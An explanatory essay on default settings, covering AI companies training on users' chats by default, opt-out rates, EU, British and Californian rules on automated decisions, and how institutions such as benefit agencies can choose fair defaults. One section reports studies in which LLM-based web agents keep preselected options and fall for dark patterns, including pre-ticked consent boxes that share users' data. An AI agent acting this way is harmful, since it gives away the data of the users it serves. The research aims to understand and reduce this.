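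The timing of an opt-out matters because a company can't easily remove a conversation from a trained model. Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* explains that switching the setting off keeps a user's chats out of future training but does not affect training that has already started or models that already exist. Users therefore have to opt out before the next training run starts to keep their chats out of it, and they don't know when that will be.

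### What AI companies do with conversations

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compared 28 policy documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and concluded that all six companies appear to train on consumers' chats by default. The evidence was weakest for Amazon, because its privacy policies did not mention the subject and the researchers had to rely on a notice in the chatbot itself. They had to read at least six documents to piece together OpenAI's rules.

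These defaults were still common in September 2026. Begeek's *Données personnelles* (2026), an article from a French technology site, lists ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot and Grok as training on conversations by default, while Meta's rules vary by country. The table compares four services.

| Service | If the user leaves the preset alone | What opting out costs or leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
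| ChatGPT | OpenAI may train on chats | The opt-out covers only new chats |
| Claude | Anthropic may train on chats and keeps them for up to five years | Models already trained stay as they are |
| Gemini | Google trains on chats and keeps them for 18 months | The user loses chat history and links to Gmail, Maps and Photos |
| Meta AI in the EU | Meta trains on chats and on adults' public posts | Other people's posts about the user may still be included |

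Until 2025, Anthropic trained on consumers' chats only if they opted in, apart from some exceptions such as chats flagged for safety review. Wheeler (2025) recorded the change to an opt-out default in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, written for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks companies' terms. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) presented the change as giving users a choice. Existing users had until 8 October 2025 to decide whether to allow training, and after that they had to choose before they could continue using Claude. If they allowed it, Anthropic would keep their new and resumed chats for five years instead of 30 days.

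Both descriptions are fair. Every active user saw the question, which removes the first two steps, but the screen favoured one answer. ICAI's *Anthropic’s Claude to Begin AI Training on User Chats by Default*, a notice from India's institute of chartered accountants, describes a prominent "Accept" button and a smaller training switch that was already on. A user who pressed the button without noticing the switch had agreed to training. The share of users who turned the switch off would still be better evidence of their wishes than the opt-out rate for a setting deep in a menu.

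Gemini users give up more when they opt out of training. Google's Keep Activity setting, which is on by default for adults, controls both chat storage and training. If a user turns it off, Google also disconnects Gemini from Gmail, Calendar, Maps, Photos and other services. *Scope and opt-out of model training on Gemini personal account chats* (2026), an article by the anoni.net community, found no option in Google's help pages to save chats while excluding them from training. ChatGPT users can do this with a switch described in OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*, so a chatbot can offer storage without training. A Gemini user who wants the assistant to read their calendar may leave training on without wanting to contribute to it.

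Opting out in one setting may not stop a company from using all of a user's data. When a Gemini user with Keep Activity off sends feedback on an answer, Google also collects the previous 24 hours of chats. Google can still use chats for safety purposes, with help from human reviewers, and it keeps the chats they review for up to three years. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, last updated in March 2026, the switch in ChatGPT's settings did not cover Sora, the company's video tool, but a request through a separate privacy portal covered both.

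These settings cover a growing amount of data. In July 2026 Google announced that it would train AI by default on photos and other material people upload through Search, but would let them opt out, according to Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* (2026).

#### Meta and European posts

In spring 2025 Meta began training its models on the public posts and comments of adult users in the EU, unless they filled in an objection form. Meta relied on "legitimate interest" as its legal basis. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, that basis allows a company to use personal data without consent if people's interests don't outweigh the company's. A German consumer organisation asked a court in Cologne to stop the training, but the court refused in May 2025.

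After a user objects, Meta may still train on a friend's public post that mentions them. Someone who has never had an account may not have seen any notice.

The EU may soon make this kind of training easier to justify. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that member states had agreed a position on the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. According to *AI*, an article by the Austrian privacy group noyb, the text would presume that companies have a legitimate interest in using personal data for AI, so they would not need consent, even for data people entered decades ago. People would keep the right to object in specific cases.

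The group calls this "digital expropriation". The change might affect Meta's users less than that phrase suggests, because Meta already trains on their data without asking them first. It could matter more for companies that now ask for consent because they doubt a court would accept legitimate interest. The change is not yet law. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that negotiations with the European Parliament come next. Members of the Parliament have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*.

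### How many people opt out

AI companies don't routinely publish how many of their users opt out of training. Better figures exist for opting out of sharing health records, although people may trust a public health service more than a technology company.

Since 2018, patients in England have been able to use the national data opt-out, which stops the National Health Service (NHS) from sharing confidential information about them for research and planning. About one patient in twenty has used it. More than a million opted out in June 2021, after the NHS announced a plan to collect family doctors' records in a central database. Newspapers and privacy campaigners publicized the plan, and the total number of opt-outs roughly doubled over that summer.

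Many of those patients may have used the wrong opt-out. The national opt-out only limited what the NHS could pass on from the database. To keep their doctor's records out of it, patients had to give their surgery a separate form. The NHS put the plan on hold, so any such mistake had no effect.

Australia saw a larger difference between two rounds of the same scheme. When it tested automatic enrolment in its online health record system in two regions in 2016, about 2 percent of people opted out. About 10 percent did so when the scheme went nationwide in 2018 and 2019, after months of public argument about privacy. The publicity probably changed some minds, because much of the coverage was critical, but it also told people that they had a choice. The 2 percent may therefore have left out people who objected but didn't know they could opt out.

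Asking people directly gives very different results from leaving them to opt out. In 2021 Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. About a year later, only around a quarter of users worldwide allowed tracking, according to the analytics firm Flurry. In a 2025 GfK survey of 1,000 Meta users in Germany, commissioned by noyb, only 7 percent wanted Meta to use their data to train AI.

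Fewer than 93 percent might actually opt out, since some respondents may have been indifferent and saying no in a survey takes no effort. Still, the survey is hard to reconcile with the idea that people who don't opt out have consented.

### The case for opt-out

Many researchers prefer opt-out rules for medical data because the people who opt in may differ from everyone else. Jack Tu and colleagues described a Canadian registry of stroke patients in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2004. The registry needed each patient's consent and got it from about half or fewer. Among patients who enrolled, 6.9 percent died in hospital, compared with 21.7 percent of those who did not enroll. Patients who were dying or unable to speak often could not give consent.

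The error this causes in an average is

m × d,

where m is the share of people missing from the data and d is the difference between the people missing and the people included. In the stroke registry d was 14.8 percentage points. If half of the patients are missing, the data put the death rate 7.4 points too low, at less than half the true figure. If only 5 percent are missing and they differ by just as much, the error is 0.7 points.

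Michelle Kho and colleagues reviewed 17 studies of consent to the use of medical records in the *BMJ* in 2009. People who agreed often differed from those who didn't in age, sex, race, income or health, but the differences did not run in a consistent direction, so researchers can't correct for them with a rule of thumb. A hospital model trained only on data from patients who consented could be wrong about the patients who need it most, and nobody could tell the direction of the error from that data.

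More data also tends to make AI tools more accurate and useful, as the Electronic Frontier Foundation accepts in *How to Opt Out of AI Tools or Training* (2026), although it argues that people should always be able to refuse. A model trained only on enthusiasts' chats might serve other people less well, though it isn't clear by how much.

The companies' treatment of business customers weakens this argument. OpenAI doesn't train on business customers' data unless they opt in, and King and colleagues found that companies typically exclude such data from training. If broad coverage were essential, the companies would need conversations from law firms and engineers as much as from teenagers doing homework. They seem willing to give up that data when customers have lawyers and can switch to another provider.

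Stroke registries and chatbots also differ in who benefits from the data. A patient whose records help improve stroke care may need that care one day, and the NHS treats everyone whether or not they share their records. A chatbot user may get a better chatbot, but the company also gets a more valuable product. Opt-out is therefore easier to defend for a public stroke registry than for a private chatbot, particularly if people hear about the registry and can leave it without losing other services.

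### Refusing an automated decision

A person who doesn't want software to decide their loan application usually has less time to opt out than a chatbot user has to opt out of data use, since the decision may take seconds. The law can ban such decisions unless an exception applies, allow them unless the person objects beforehand, or allow them and let the person ask for a human to review the decision afterwards. The EU, California and Britain have each chosen a different combination of these rules.

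#### The EU's ban

In theory, the default in the EU is a human decision. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes Article 22 of the GDPR as a general ban on decisions made only by software. Article 22 covers decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, such as refusing credit.

The exceptions are broad, however. An organisation may automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand a human review, give their side and contest the result. To do so, they must take much the same four steps as someone refusing data use: learn that software made the decision, find out whom to ask, ask in time to prevent the damage, and put up with the wait.

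The ban also applies only to decisions "based solely on" automated processing, so an organisation could try to avoid it by having a person sign off on each decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole by ruling that SCHUFA, a German credit agency, itself makes an automated decision when it calculates a score, if a lender "draws strongly" on that score. A tool like Kentucky's bail sheet, which judges overrode about half the time, would probably still fall outside the ban.

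In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 to set out when automated decisions are allowed, and to let a company rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the same decision. AK Europa objects that this would move away from the general ban. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed an early draft from the member states that appeared to drop the change (EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026)). The existing Article 22 applies until the Council and Parliament agree on a text.

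#### Britain and California

Britain inherited the EU's rule but loosened it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026, organisations have generally been able to let software alone make serious decisions about people, unless a decision relies on sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. They must tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and get a human to intervene. The law counts a decision as automated if no human had "meaningful" involvement, so a quick signature should not be enough to avoid these duties.

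California's privacy regulator adopted rules in 2025 that let people opt out of an automated decision before it is made. The rules cover decisions about lending, housing, education, jobs and health care in which software replaces or substantially replaces human judgment. A business must tell people in advance that it uses such a system. Businesses that already use one have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

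A Californian business doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human with the authority to change the decision. Many businesses will probably prefer this, because only people who dislike the result will appeal. Employers and schools also don't have to offer the opt-out for some decisions if their system works for its purpose and doesn't discriminate unlawfully.

| | If the person does nothing | What they can ask for |
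|---|---|---|
| EU | A human decides, unless an exception applies | Human review under the contract and consent exceptions |
| Britain | Software may decide, with tighter limits for sensitive data | Human review afterwards |
| California | Software may decide | An opt-out beforehand, or often a human appeal instead |

The new rules would not help Californians on unemployment benefits, because the state's privacy law covers businesses and not government agencies. The final list of decisions in the rules also leaves out insurance.

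#### A ban compared with a right to ask

Suppose a lender's software would refuse 1,000 applications, 100 of them wrongly. If people have to request a human review and half get past each of three steps, about 12 of the 100 wrongly refused applicants reach a human. If the human corrects 80 percent of those mistakes, 10 people get their loans. Under a ban on automated refusals, a human reviews all 1,000 applications but has much less time for each. Even if the human catches only 20 percent of the mistakes, 20 people get their loans.

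The ban does better with these invented figures, but it would do worse if rushed reviewers caught fewer than one mistake in ten. The comparison therefore depends on how carefully people check, which the wording of Article 22 can't guarantee. The lender also pays for 1,000 reviews under the ban, instead of perhaps a hundred.

A person who gets a human decision may not be better off. Most of the bail judges in the study by Angelova and colleagues did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and a human decision can take weeks longer. But the applicant may have information that the software lacks, such as that the debt on their file belongs to someone else with the same name. The right to a human decision is most valuable to these applicants, provided they find out what was in the file.

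### AI agents that meet a default

An AI agent acting for a person could spare them several of the steps in opting out, since it can read every notice and search every menu. Whether it would change a preselected option is an empirical question.

Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, tested this in a simulated online grocery. They ran 3,600 agents on six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They prompted each agent to buy ingredients for a meal with friends and to choose the product it preferred from two options in each of six categories, such as tomatoes or coffee. For a third of the agents, the shop had already selected one of the two.

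The researchers varied which product the shop preselected, so agents would have ended up with the preselected product half the time if preselection had no effect. They kept it about 92 percent of the time with reasoning off and about 86 percent of the time with reasoning set to high. Preselection therefore changed about 84 percent of the choices that would otherwise have gone to the other product with reasoning off (42 of 50 percentage points), and about 72 percent with reasoning set to high.

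Results varied widely between models. With high reasoning, Gemini 3.5 Flash kept the preselected product only 48 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent without reasoning. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, always kept it. More reasoning also didn't reduce every kind of influence. When the shop labelled one product as having the highest customer satisfaction instead of preselecting it, agents chose that product 96 percent of the time without reasoning and 98 percent with it.

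Halimeh and colleagues note that the agents were more responsive than the people in the original experiment. But the user had expressed no preference between the products, so keeping the preselected tomatoes did them no obvious harm. The customer satisfaction label could even be useful. A tougher test would use a default that could harm the user if the agent kept it.

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested agents on 16 manipulative designs, including a pre-ticked box in a subscription process that consented to the use of personal information for personalised advertising. Across the designs, agents often failed to recognise the manipulation, and even when they did, they tended to put finishing the task first. Human supervision helped them avoid more of the manipulative designs, but it took up the attention that people use agents to save.

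*Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025) found that agents fell for a single manipulative design 41 percent of the time on average. The designs included more than defaults, so that figure doesn't measure how often agents leave a box ticked. All three studies used models older than the best available in December 2026. The Gemini result suggests that some models can learn to ignore a preselected option.

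How an agent handles consent boxes matters more than how one person does, because many people use the same model. If it leaves the boxes ticked, it will share the data of all the users who didn't tell it otherwise, including those who would have unticked the boxes themselves. If its developer instructs it to refuse optional data sharing, it opts those users out without their having to find the setting. The developer's instruction becomes the default for everyone who uses the agent, but a developer that trains on its own users' chats may be reluctant to give it.

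## How an institution should choose its defaults

Software can harm people even when it works exactly as its operator intends. The fault lay in Michigan's rules, which MiDAS followed when it recorded unanswered questionnaires as fraud.

An institution can check whether a deployment also serves the people it affects by working out the best default twice, using different values of w, the weight a decision-maker gives to somebody else's loss. It first counts only its own costs (w = 0), then counts a claimant's loss as fully as its own (w = 1). If the same default is best both times, the deployment serves both the institution and the people it affects. If not, their interests conflict, and somebody has to decide how much each should count.

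Often the interests of the agency and the people affected don't conflict. HMRC's suspensions took up staff time as well as families' money, and the National Audit Office counted more than 22,500 calls from claimants in the first rollout. Checking payroll records first would have been better for both sides. The conflict is sharpest over entitled people who never reply. The agency saves a payment every month for each of them and has no calls from them to handle, so if it considers only its budget, it has no reason to find them.

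Claimants also differ from one another. Someone who has moved abroad may want the money to continue but isn't entitled to it. The institution can't give every claimant what they want, but it can serve this person by telling them early, before the debt grows.

In laboratory experiments, Altmann, Falk and Grunewald (2022) found that participants' willingness to accept a default depended partly on how closely the setter's interests matched their own. But participants followed defaults more often than advice containing the same information. An institution whose interests conflict with those of its claimants can therefore harm them more with a bad default than with bad advice.

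### Four theories of the best default

Much of the theory concerns American workplace pensions, where employees want to save different amounts and the employer has to pick one default rate for all of them.

#### Minimise the losses of people who stay

In 2003 Thaler and Sunstein suggested choosing the default that the fewest people opt out of. Most people then get something close to what they want, and few have to spend time changing it. Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov (2015), in *The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401(k) Plans*, compared several explanations of why employees stick with defaults. The best default contribution rate was similar under each, which is reassuring for an employer that doesn't know the right explanation.

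Later work shows when the suggestion fails. Bernheim and Mueller Gastell (2020), in *Optimal Default Options*, give each person who stays with the default a weight of

η × (1 − 1 / (3β)),

and show that the best default is roughly the one with the highest weighted total of people who stay. Here η is how costly that person finds it to leave, relative to the average. β shows how accurately they judge that cost. It is 1 if they judge it correctly and 0.5 if they act as though leaving were twice as costly as it is. With β at 1, the weight is positive and the institution should want people to stay. Below one third it turns negative, because so many people are putting up with a default that they could easily improve on.

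When people choose between a few separate options instead of on a sliding scale, the weight becomes η, which is never negative. Someone who keeps a 3 percent saving rate probably wanted a slightly different one, whereas most people who keep one of two options wanted that option, as long as leaving is easy. The formula is exact only when the difficulty of leaving is close to zero, though simulations suggest it works reasonably well when leaving is harder.

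None of this applies directly to benefits, because people who aren't entitled to a payment also want to keep it, so the default with the fewest opt-outs would be to pay everyone indefinitely. Bernheim and Mueller Gastell also consider cases in which one person's choice affects others. They find that the best default then moves away from the most popular option, by an amount that depends on how large those effects are.

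#### Push people to decide

A slightly bad default can cost someone more than a terrible one. If a default costs an employee $10 a month and they put off changing it for three years, they lose $360. If the default costs $200 a month, they may change it on the first day and lose only the time it takes to fill in the form.

Carroll, Choi and colleagues, in *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (2009), turned this into a model. An employee at the wrong saving rate loses an amount that grows with the square of the distance from the rate they want. The effort of changing it varies from day to day, so waiting for a quiet day can make sense, but people who overrate today's trouble wait too long. The best policy depends on how badly they procrastinate and how much their wishes differ:

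- If people procrastinate little and want similar things, the default should be in the middle.
- If they procrastinate little but want very different things, it should be towards one end. Those who want the other end will leave quickly, and the rest can take their time.
- If they procrastinate badly, the employer should make everyone choose at once, unless their wishes are nearly identical.

#### Require an active choice

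Carroll and colleagues also studied a company that had, more or less by accident, required new employees to choose whether to join its pension. Until November 1997, they had 30 days to return a form stating their decision. The company then moved to a telephone system in which people who did nothing stayed out. The form raised enrolment by 28 percentage points compared with the telephone system. Employees who had to choose also immediately picked saving rates that they would otherwise have taken up to 30 months to reach.

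Only 5 percent of employees failed to return the pension form, even though the only consequence was staying out of the pension. The form came with legally required tax and employment papers, and the personnel department followed up with those who were late. A benefit agency that mails a letter to someone's last known address has neither advantage.

Whether people gain from having to choose depends on why they would otherwise have stayed. Suppose a default costs someone L, and they behave as though leaving would cost them k. Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity*, let π stand for the share of k that is a real cost, such as time, and not a mistake. Making that person choose then changes their welfare by

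L − π × k.

If people with an L of $100 and a k of $250 are required to choose, they gain $100 if none of the cost is real and lose $150 if all of it is. They break even when π, the share of the cost that is real, is 40 percent. Across a whole population, requiring a choice can be the best policy or the worst, depending on π, which can't be inferred from people's choices alone. At the firm Goldin and Reck studied, requiring a choice was best if π was below 8 percent, which corresponds to a real cost of about $160 for the typical employee. Above that, the best default was the one the fewest people opted out of. Their paper *Rationalizations and mistakes* (2018) discusses the same uncertainty in the take-up of social programmes.

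People who must choose may also choose badly. In *Rethinking Nudge*, Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar (2020) distinguish the effort of ticking a box from the effort of finding out which box to tick. When ticking is easy and finding out is hard, people may opt out of a good default without understanding it. About 60 percent of American employees opted out of a default of saving nothing, and a similar share opted out of a default of saving 3 percent. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar think much of this opting out was uninformed.

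#### Set the default against whoever knows more

In 1989 the law professor Ian Ayres and the economist Robert Gertner argued that a default should sometimes be one that the better-informed party dislikes, so that this party has to share what it knows. Their best-known example is an English case from 1854, *Hadley v Baxendale*. A mill stood idle because a carrier was late delivering its broken crankshaft, and the court refused to make the carrier pay for the lost profits because the carrier had no reason to expect them. Under that rule, a customer who could lose an unusually large amount has to tell the carrier in advance, and the carrier can then take more care or charge more.

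When a benefit agency flags a claim, it knows why it did so, what evidence would settle the matter, and often what the payroll records contain. The agency could argue that the claimant is better informed because they know where they live, but a default against the claimant won't get them to disclose information if they don't know what they are supposed to disclose.

#### Which theory fits which party

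A harsh default prompts people to make an active choice only if they respond to what they stand to lose. They do in the effort-cost model, but mostly don't in the attention model. In the drug plan lottery, among the patients with the most to lose, being assigned the worst plan instead of the best led only about four more people in a hundred to make an active choice. All hundred stood to lose about $1,040 on average by staying, after allowing for the premium on their old plan, which is roughly $25,000 in losses for each extra person who made a choice. Brot-Goldberg and colleagues conclude that policy should guide such people to the options that suit them best, rather than rely on incentives to make them choose.

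Goldin and Reck's result is also harder to apply when people keep a default because they never noticed the decision. In that case π is zero, and requiring a choice looks ideal. But in their main argument, a terrible default and a required choice are equivalent because everyone responds to both. An agency can't make an absent claimant answer, and it still has to decide whether to send next month's payment, so a "required" choice ends up penalizing people who don't respond.

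For claimants, the safest approach is to minimise the losses of those who do nothing. Reviewers are at the screen and the institution pays them to decide, so it can require an active choice from them with no answer filled in. Institutions and vendors have lawyers and deadline calendars, and they meet the same rule thousands of times, so they will usually notice a default that costs them money. Michigan's law that treats a medical request as approved if the insurer misses the deadline is a penalty default of this kind.

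### Testing six rules

#### Silence does not end an entitlement

Under this rule, an agency may pause a payment when someone doesn't reply, but the person keeps the right to the money. When they get in touch, the agency looks at their evidence and pays whatever it owes. An agency following this rule could not have turned Teddy Broe away for appealing too late.

But ineligible people also keep getting paid by staying silent. The National Audit Office reports that fraud and error in child benefit came to about £270 million in 2024–25, or 2.0 percent of spending, and that most of it occurs because claimants have not told HMRC about a change in their circumstances. If HMRC could never interrupt a payment when a claimant failed to reply, someone who had emigrated could keep receiving the benefit by ignoring every letter.

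Allowing a pause answers most of this objection, but it leaves the agency with debts it can't budget for. A claimant might come forward after eight years, when the records that would settle the case no longer exist. Some time limit is therefore reasonable, but it should be measured in years and start when the person learns of the decision, not on the date of a letter they may never have seen.

#### A person reviews refusals, but not necessarily approvals

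Wrong refusals are harder for an institution to notice than wrong approvals, so refusals should get the extra checking. Several American states already require this of health insurers. But having a person do the checking may not help. Most of the bail judges Angelova and colleagues studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and Anthropic's automated check stopped far more dangerous commands than people did.

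Suppose software refuses 1,000 claims, 100 of them wrongly, and a wrong refusal is four times as bad as a wrong approval. A reviewer overturns a share a of the wrong refusals and a share b of the correct ones. The review does more good than harm only if

100 × a × 4 > 900 × b,

so the reviewer has to be at least 2.25 times as likely to overturn a wrong refusal as a correct one. A tired reviewer who overturns one case in ten more or less at random fails this test. They correct 10 wrong refusals, which count for 40, and create 90 wrong approvals. A reviewer who signs everything creates no new mistakes but delays every case.

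An institution can measure a and b by putting cases with known answers into the queue. It can use the same cases to check whether reviewers get worse late in the day or after their hundredth file, and so decide how many files each should handle. If a second automated check has a better ratio than people do, the institution should use it to pick out doubtful refusals.

People are most useful when they can get information the software doesn't have. Allegheny County's call screeners caught many wrong scores, perhaps because they had heard the phone call. A benefits reviewer who calls the claimant has a similar advantage over one who rereads the file. An institution also needs to reverse the rule where wrong approvals are the mistakes that go unnoticed, as with coding agents.

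#### Accepting and rejecting take equal effort

Making a recommendation as much work to accept as to reject wastes time if the recommendation is nearly always right. Suppose a reviewer accepts 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and has to spend 30 seconds giving a reason for each. That adds more than eight hours. If the reviewer catches five more mistakes as a result, each takes 100 minutes of extra work. That is worth it to prevent a family from losing a month's income, but not to correct a minor clerical error.

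Making rejection as easy as acceptance also makes it easier for people to override the system on a mistaken hunch. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, extra work discouraged both good and bad corrections. Requiring the same number of clicks for either choice also doesn't remove the blame an official expects for a mistake.

Removing a preselected answer may also achieve less than hoped. *Options to design more ethical and still successful default nudges* (Lemken, 2021) reviewed 61 studies, a few of which tested an unwanted default, a neutral choice and a favoured default. In these, replacing the unwanted default with a neutral choice tended to change behaviour less than replacing the neutral choice with the favoured default.

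A better rule would require extra work for whichever decision harms the affected person, whatever the software recommends. Reviewers would have to give a written reason for stopping a payment but not for continuing it. This deliberately favours claimants, and some reviewers will let doubtful claims through to avoid writing a reason. That is a reasonable trade-off if wrongly stopping a payment is several times as bad as wrongly continuing one.

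#### Thresholds come from stated costs

If officials have to state how much worse it is to stop an entitled person's payment than to pay an ineligible person, they can choose a figure that justifies the threshold they already wanted. Caetano, Davis and colleagues (2022) warn in *De-Risking Automated Decisions*, a guide to AI governance, that organisations have reasons to underestimate risk whenever there is room for discretion. Risk and compliance practitioners told them the same.

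Existing figures can also be one-sided. HMRC estimated a return of £14 for every £1 spent on its child benefit check, while the Cabinet Office and the Treasury usually expect at least £3. This kind of return compares the money saved with the cost of running the check, so it leaves out the effect on a family of a month without income.

Stating the ratio makes this omission visible. People who disagree about the ratio may also find that they are closer than they thought. If one person believes a wrongful stop is three times as bad as a missed case and another believes it is five times as bad, they should want thresholds of 75 and 83 percent respectively, and they need to argue only about the cases in between. An institution can publish the ratio together with the number of cases that would be decided differently if it were higher or lower.

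#### Changing a default counts as changing policy

HMRC's managers moved the payroll check and lengthened the form without asking anyone senior. The National Audit Office found that no single senior official was responsible for the whole scheme, and that HMRC did not formally assess the risks of these decisions. A cross-government board had approved the rollout, but HMRC didn't have to tell the board when it changed the process. ICE likewise removed its tool's release recommendation in a software update.

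Requiring publication, approval and a pilot for each such change would have slowed these decisions, but also the fixes. HMRC changed its process within two to four weeks of problems appearing. A committee that took three months to approve those fixes would have left thousands of families waiting.

The institution should therefore require prior approval only for changes that make it harder for affected people to keep or recover something. Changes that make it easier can take effect at once and go to the committee later. An agency can publish what happens after a flag, but it should show the triggers only to its auditors, because a public list would help people avoid being flagged. This disclosure is unlikely to weaken the default, since Lemken found that disclosed defaults work about as well as undisclosed ones.

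A pilot can be small. HMRC had opened 23,794 enquiries by the time it stopped. When it restarted, it opened only 50 new cases a week at first and later 100, with quality checks and follow-up calls to claimants. If an agency expects 40 percent of the people it flags to be eligible and the true figure is 60 percent, a random sample of 100 closed cases will almost certainly reveal the problem, because chance would move the result by only about five points either way. A sample of 100 is too small to reveal a problem that affects one region or a few unusual families, so a pilot should include extra cases from groups for whom the data may be wrong.

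#### The institution checks decisions nobody contested

Appeals can't show how many people accepted a wrong decision, which is why the two hypothetical insurers from earlier looked identical. If each checked a random sample of 100 refusals that nobody appealed, insurer A would find about 12 mistakes and insurer B about 80. Even 20 cases each would be enough to tell them apart.

Auditors need a larger sample when mistakes are rare. If they find no mistakes in n randomly chosen cases, they can be about 95 percent confident that the true error rate is below 3/n. Finding no mistakes in a sample of 300 therefore suggests that fewer than 1 percent of the decisions are wrong.

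Auditors won't find mistakes if they only check that staff followed the procedure. Michigan's examiners applied the same logic trees as MiDAS, so such an audit would have passed almost everything. Auditors have to find out whether the person was entitled, which may mean visiting someone who ignored four letters. At $200 a case, 300 cases would cost $60,000. Some people will also resent a visit about a decision they had accepted.

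The harder problem is that an institution may not want to find its system's mistakes. Caetano and colleagues write that in companies, front-line managers usually check their own work, a compliance team checks the managers, and internal auditors report directly to the board. They point out that AI can weaken all of these checks, because the system's rules may be unreadable and it may keep no record of its reasons. Checking the facts of a sample of cases avoids this problem, since an auditor can find that a model cut off someone who was entitled to benefits without understanding the model. An outside body should choose the sample and publish the results, because otherwise the agency could quietly stop checking once the results were bad.

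### An invented benefit system

An agency pays a benefit of $500 a month. A model flags 2,000 claims, 1,200 from people who are entitled and 800 from people who aren't. The agency can respond in four ways, and the comparison covers one year.

This example assumes that three quarters of entitled people answer a letter, and that half of the rest get in touch once their payments stop. The agency takes a month to restore a payment, and those who never get in touch go without for the rest of the year. Ineligible people can't prove that they are entitled, so the agency doesn't restore their payments once it stops them.

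If the agency stops all 2,000 payments at once, 1,050 entitled people go without for one month and 150 for twelve, a total of 2,850 months. A payroll check beforehand clears half of the entitled people, but it also wrongly clears 40 ineligible people, whom the agency then pays all year. If the agency also gives a month's notice, people who answer the letter lose nothing. In the last design, payments continue for two more months while investigators follow up on the 910 people who didn't prove their entitlement, at a cost of $200 per person. The investigators find 100 of the 150 entitled people in that group.

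Let h be how many times worse it is for an entitled person to miss a month's payment than for the agency to pay an ineligible person for a month. The last column uses an h of 4, so each missed month counts as $2,000.

| Design | Months entitled people go without | Months the agency pays ineligible people | Total cost if h = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | 2,850 | 0 | $5.7 million |
| Payroll check, then stop | 1,425 | 480 | $3.1 million |
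| Payroll check, a month's notice, then stop | 900 | 1,240 | $2.4 million |
| Payroll check, notice, investigation, then stop | 250 | 2,760 | $2.1 million |

The ranking depends on h. The payroll check is worthwhile if h is above about 0.3, so almost anyone should want it. Adding notice is worthwhile above about 1.4, and adding the investigation above about 2.9. If the agency repays missed months later, some officials might put h at 2, in which case they should give notice but skip the investigation. A family that misses its rent might put h much higher.

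An agency that looked only at its own budget would choose the first design. Under that design, it pays no ineligible people and saves $900,000 over the year because 150 entitled people never get in touch. The best default therefore changes as the agency gives more weight to claimants, and comparing w = 0 with w = 1 should reveal this conflict.

A simple threshold would have given the wrong answer here. After the month's notice, about 84 percent of the 910 remaining people are ineligible. That is above the 80 percent threshold for an h of 4, so under the formula their payments would stop immediately. But a wrongful stop in this system lasts six months on average, while the investigation adds only two months of payments for each ineligible person. The formula works only if the harms it compares are measured over the full length of each mistake.

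Under the other rules, the payroll check can approve people automatically. An investigator who wants to stop a payment must first record a reason and try to phone the claimant. Anyone who comes forward later gets the money they are owed, subject to a long time limit.

At the end of the year, auditors trace a random 200 of the people whose payments stopped and who never objected. If the agency investigates before stopping payments, about 6 of the 200 should turn out to be entitled to them, compared with about 32 if it stops payments immediately. If the auditors find 30 instead of the expected 6, the investigators aren't reaching people and the agency should change the process.

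#### When stopping first is right

Suppose the same agency matches its records with death certificates, using names, birth dates and identity numbers. It finds 1,000 matches, of which 990 are correct and 10 belong to living people. Giving a month's notice would cost the agency $495,000 in payments to people who have died, and their relatives may have spent the money before the agency asks for it back. If it stops the payments at once and restores the 10 wrong ones within a month, the harm to living people at an h of 4 counts as $20,000. Even if all 10 went unpaid for a year, the harm would count as $240,000. The agency should stop the payments first and have someone ready to restore a payment the same day a living claimant calls.

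Stopping payment first can also protect the claimant. If the bank details on 500 claims are changed overnight from the same computer, the next payments will probably go to a thief, so the claimants would get nothing even if the agency paid. The agency should hold the money and ring each claimant on the number it had before the change.
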